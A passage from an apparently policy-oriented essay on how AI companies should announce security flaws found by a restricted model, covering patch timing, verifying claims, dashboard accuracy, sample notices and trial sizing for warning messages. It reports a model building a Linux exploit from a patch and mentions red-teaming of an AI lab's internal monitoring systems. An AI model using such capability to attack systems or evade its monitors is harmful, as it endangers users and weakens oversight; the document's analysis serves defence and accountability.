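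An attacker's second route is to use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, which puts users at risk until they install it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos only a known flaw's catalogue number and the code change that fixed it. In one case, the model built a working attack on Linux in under a day, for less than $2,000. When a software maker releases a patch, it should therefore tell users immediately to install it, because a round-up at the end of the month would come too late.

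Waiting for every patch can also delay patching. Landolt and colleagues describe earlier economic research in which a disclosure deadline helped by making software makers patch sooner. For the flaws it hashed in April, Anthropic set a limit of 135 days after reporting each one. Flaws it had reported by May 22 would have reached that limit by early October, when most of them were probably still unpatched. If a company publishes at that point, it should tell users how to protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature.

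### Uncertainty and commercial interest

An announcement like Anthropic's combines several uncertain claims, and the company knows much more about some than others. It can check whether a flaw is real, but it can only estimate when attackers will have a similar model, and it has little idea how likely a particular reader is to be attacked. The phrase "could be severe" covers all of these claims but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A clearer statement would be: "We have confirmed 900 of the 1,000 flaws we checked. We think there is a 70% chance that a model anyone can download will match this one within a year. We can't estimate the risk to your own accounts."

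The company should also state its commercial interest next to the warning, for example, "We sell this model, but you don't need it to protect yourself." This might reassure readers or draw their attention to a motive they hadn't considered. Nobody has tested which is more likely, so the reason to include the statement is honesty. If the company recommends its own product, it should also name a free or competing alternative.

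### What outsiders can check

Governments could in principle vouch for a company's claims, but many people told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, in open-ended answers, that officials lacked the technical staff to judge AI systems. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation", and another described policymakers as poorly equipped to tell hype from technical reality. The researchers collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, mostly from people who had worked for the US government.

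*Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) has this finding as its headline, but the survey gives no percentage for it because respondents raised the problem in their own words and were not all asked whether they agreed. The sample was also not random, and the work had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on building superintelligent AI until scientists agree it can be done safely. The finding does not apply to every government. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos within days of the announcement, though it needed access to the model to do so.

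Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed rules for research papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list every safety claim, the conditions under which it holds and the material someone would need to check it. The strength of a claim would then depend on who could see that material. The proposal is mainly about claims that a model is safe enough to release, and it doesn't cover press announcements, but Anthropic's April claims fit its three levels quite well:

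- **Public evidence.** Anyone could examine the OpenBSD flaw, because Anthropic had published the details after the patch. A company can state such a claim without qualification.
- **Confidential evidence.** The AI Security Institute could test the model's hacking ability, although the public could not. A company can state this firmly if it also gives the limits of the test.
- **Evidence nobody outside can see.** This covered most of the thousands of unpatched flaws. Under the proposal, a company could mention them as background but could not rest an important conclusion on them.

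Vishwarupe and colleagues used Mythos as an example and considered Anthropic's disclosure the most cooperative then available, yet outsiders still could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety. The hashes Anthropic published do not solve this because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, the hashed files could be empty.

Independent experts could test whether the flaws a company reports are mostly real without checking every one. They could sign a confidentiality agreement, choose 200 flaws at random from the company's full list and try to reproduce them. If 180 turned out to be real, the share of real flaws in the whole list would probably lie between 85% and 93%, whether the list contained 3,000 flaws or 30,000. The 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors reviewed could not be used for such an estimate, because they were not a random sample.

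*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for models that companies use internally, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for trusted outsiders. As an example of why access matters, it describes how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

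### Reporting whether the warning came true

In April Anthropic promised to report on its progress within 90 days, and it published a first update after 45. Anthropic wrote that the main obstacle had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. Its dashboard is a good model for other companies because it gives a date, running totals and the number of patches, even though that number is unflattering.

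The dashboard's terms have caused trouble. A flaw counts as "disclosed" once the company has reported it to the software's maintainer, but many readers would take the word to mean that the public knows about it. Anthropic uses "patched upstream" to mean that the project has fixed its code, whether or not anyone has installed the fix.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's published list of individual flaws about five months after the launch. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the list showed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about flaws. Differences in definitions or update times might explain the mismatch in totals, but the gap in severity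 is harder to dismiss because, according to VulnCheck, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had overestimated severity.

Unexplained numbers also make readers suspicious. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier noticed that almost none of the reported flaws had patches, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected to being asked to trust Anthropic without the details. The company could have addressed this in advance by stating next to the totals how long patches usually take and how many reports had turned out to be wrong.

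A follow-up report should give the share of flaws that software makers confirmed, their own severity ratings, the share patched, and any figures on installation. It should also check the company's forecasts, which is possible only if the original announcement made them specific. A forecast of "months", not "years", can't be scored unless it says what will happen in that time. A forecast that can be scored is "We think there is a 70% chance that a downloadable model will take over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network by June 2027". A single miss would not discredit a 70% forecast, but about seven in ten such forecasts should come true.

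### A model announcement in three versions

The companies, products and flaws below are invented. Larkfield AI has restricted a model called Heron, which found flaws in OpenChart, a program that hospitals use for patient records, and in Fern phones. On March 1, Larkfield can tell the public that it is restricting Heron, without naming either product, and write privately to the maintainers.

> **To the maintainers of OpenChart, from Larkfield AI, March 1.** Heron has found nine flaws in OpenChart that outside testers have reproduced. The worst lets an attacker read patient records without a password. We attach instructions for reproducing each flaw and a draft patch. Please tell us by March 8 whether you can release a patch for the worst flaw by April 1. We expect the draft to take you about two days to check. If you have nobody free, we will pay a developer of your choice. We will keep the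 details private until you release the patch or until May 30, whichever comes first. If you need longer, please tell us why. We sell access to Heron, but you don't need it to fix these flaws.

Hospitals hear when they can install something, and they hear from the people who maintain the program.

> **To hospital IT teams, from the OpenChart project, April 1**
>
> Install OpenChart 8.2 by April 8. It fixes a flaw in versions 6.0 to 8.1 that lets an attacker read patient records without a password. You can find your version under Settings, then About. We know of no attacks yet, but attackers can study the patch and may have a working attack within a day. Test the update on a spare server first. Allow four hours for testing and ten minutes for the restart. If attacks begin, we will email you, and you should then install the update without further testing. If you can't update by April 8, disconnect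 the server from the internet. Larkfield AI found this flaw with a model it sells. The national cyber security agency has tested the flaw and the patch.

The householder needs to know much less.

> **To Fern phone owners, from Fern, April 1**
>
> Switch on automatic updates today. Open Settings, tap Updates and choose Automatic. This is free and takes less than a minute. Your phone will then install tonight's update, which stops thieves from using a newly found flaw to unlock stolen phones. We don't know of anyone who has used the flaw. The Fern 4 and older phones can't receive the update, so if you have one, choose Help in Settings to see what you can do. An AI model found the flaw, but you don't need to buy any AI product to protect your phone.

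The householder's version puts the step to take before the threat, in case people stop reading after the first line. It also leaves out power grids and national security, which a phone owner can't protect. Anyone adapting these notices should keep the dates realistic, because a hospital that is given a week to test a patch and can't do it may ignore the next deadline.

### Defaults, attackers and leaks

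A sceptic could reply that no wording will protect as many people as software that protects them without asking. Suppose 48 of every 100 phones install updates automatically, and a successful message might raise this to 51. If the manufacturer instead turned automatic updates on for everyone and five owners in 100 turned them off, the figure would be 95. Anthropic describes the Firefox browser as close to the best case for defenders because it downloads fixes in the background.

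Device manufacturers are the most important audience for an announcement, ahead of households, because a few dozen of them can change the settings of hundreds of millions of devices. An AI company should publicly ask them to make secure settings the default. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies said that software that is secure by default "must become standard practice", but they did not say which settings to change or by when. Secure defaults can't help a phone that no longer receives patches or a hospital that has to test updates before installing them.

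Publicity may also alert attackers, and the danger depends on what the company publishes. A statement that a model is good at finding flaws gives attackers little they can use without a similar model. Naming the affected product is riskier because it shows them where to look. Anthropic's April post labelled one of its hashes as a smartphone lock-screen bypass, which revealed that such a flaw existed but not which phone had it. A company can reduce the risk further by leaving out such labels until the patch is ready.

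Silence is also risky, because news of a dangerous model may leak, as it did with Mythos. So an AI company should write a short holding statement as soon as it recognises a dangerous ability. The statement could cover who has access, what software makers are doing and when the public will hear more. There is no direct evidence of how much trust this would preserve, but it would at least get advice into the first day's news.

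### Testing a message before release

A company can't show a secret announcement to thousands of people without the news getting out, so it can test the wording months earlier on an ordinary update and keep the best version as a template. To see which version works best, it would need a partner that can see who switches on automatic updates or two-step login, such as a phone manufacturer or an email provider.

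The partner would randomly divide its customers into four groups. The first would get no message initially, the second a description of the threat, the third the step to take, and the fourth both. After a week, the partner would count how many people in each group had taken the step. Everyone should then get the most effective version. Because the no-message group would wait a week for advice, the trial should not use a flaw attackers are already exploiting. The partner would count again after three months to see whether people had kept up the step.

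The number of people needed in each group depends on the share who would act without the message (*p₁*) and the share who would act with it (*p₂*):

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Using 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The stricter experiments on fear messages suggest that a rise from 20% to 23% is a realistic estimate for behaviour. Detecting that rise takes 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes only about 290. A company that tests its message on 300 people could therefore easily discard a message that works.

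A trial with four groups of 2,900 people, or 11,600 in total, is large enough to compare any two versions of the message, but not to show whether threat and advice strengthen each other. If the effect of adding the threat is three percentage points larger when the message also contains advice, detecting that difference takes about 5,900 people in each group. If only three in ten people open the message, a three-point rise among readers is a rise of only 0.9 points among everyone who was sent it, and detecting that takes about 32,000 people in each group. Large email providers and phone manufacturers have enough customers for this, but most AI companies' research panels are too small.

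Most countries have too few hospitals for a trial of this kind. A software supplier could measure how many days each hospital takes to install a patch, which gives more information than recording only whether the hospital installed it. The trial would need about 175 hospitals in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

The partner should also ask a random subset of each group the questions about fatalism and distrust, and decide in advance how to use the answers. For example, it might reject any version that makes more people agree that precautions are pointless, even if slightly more people update after reading it. Without such a rule, a company could choose whichever result supports the announcement it already wanted to make.
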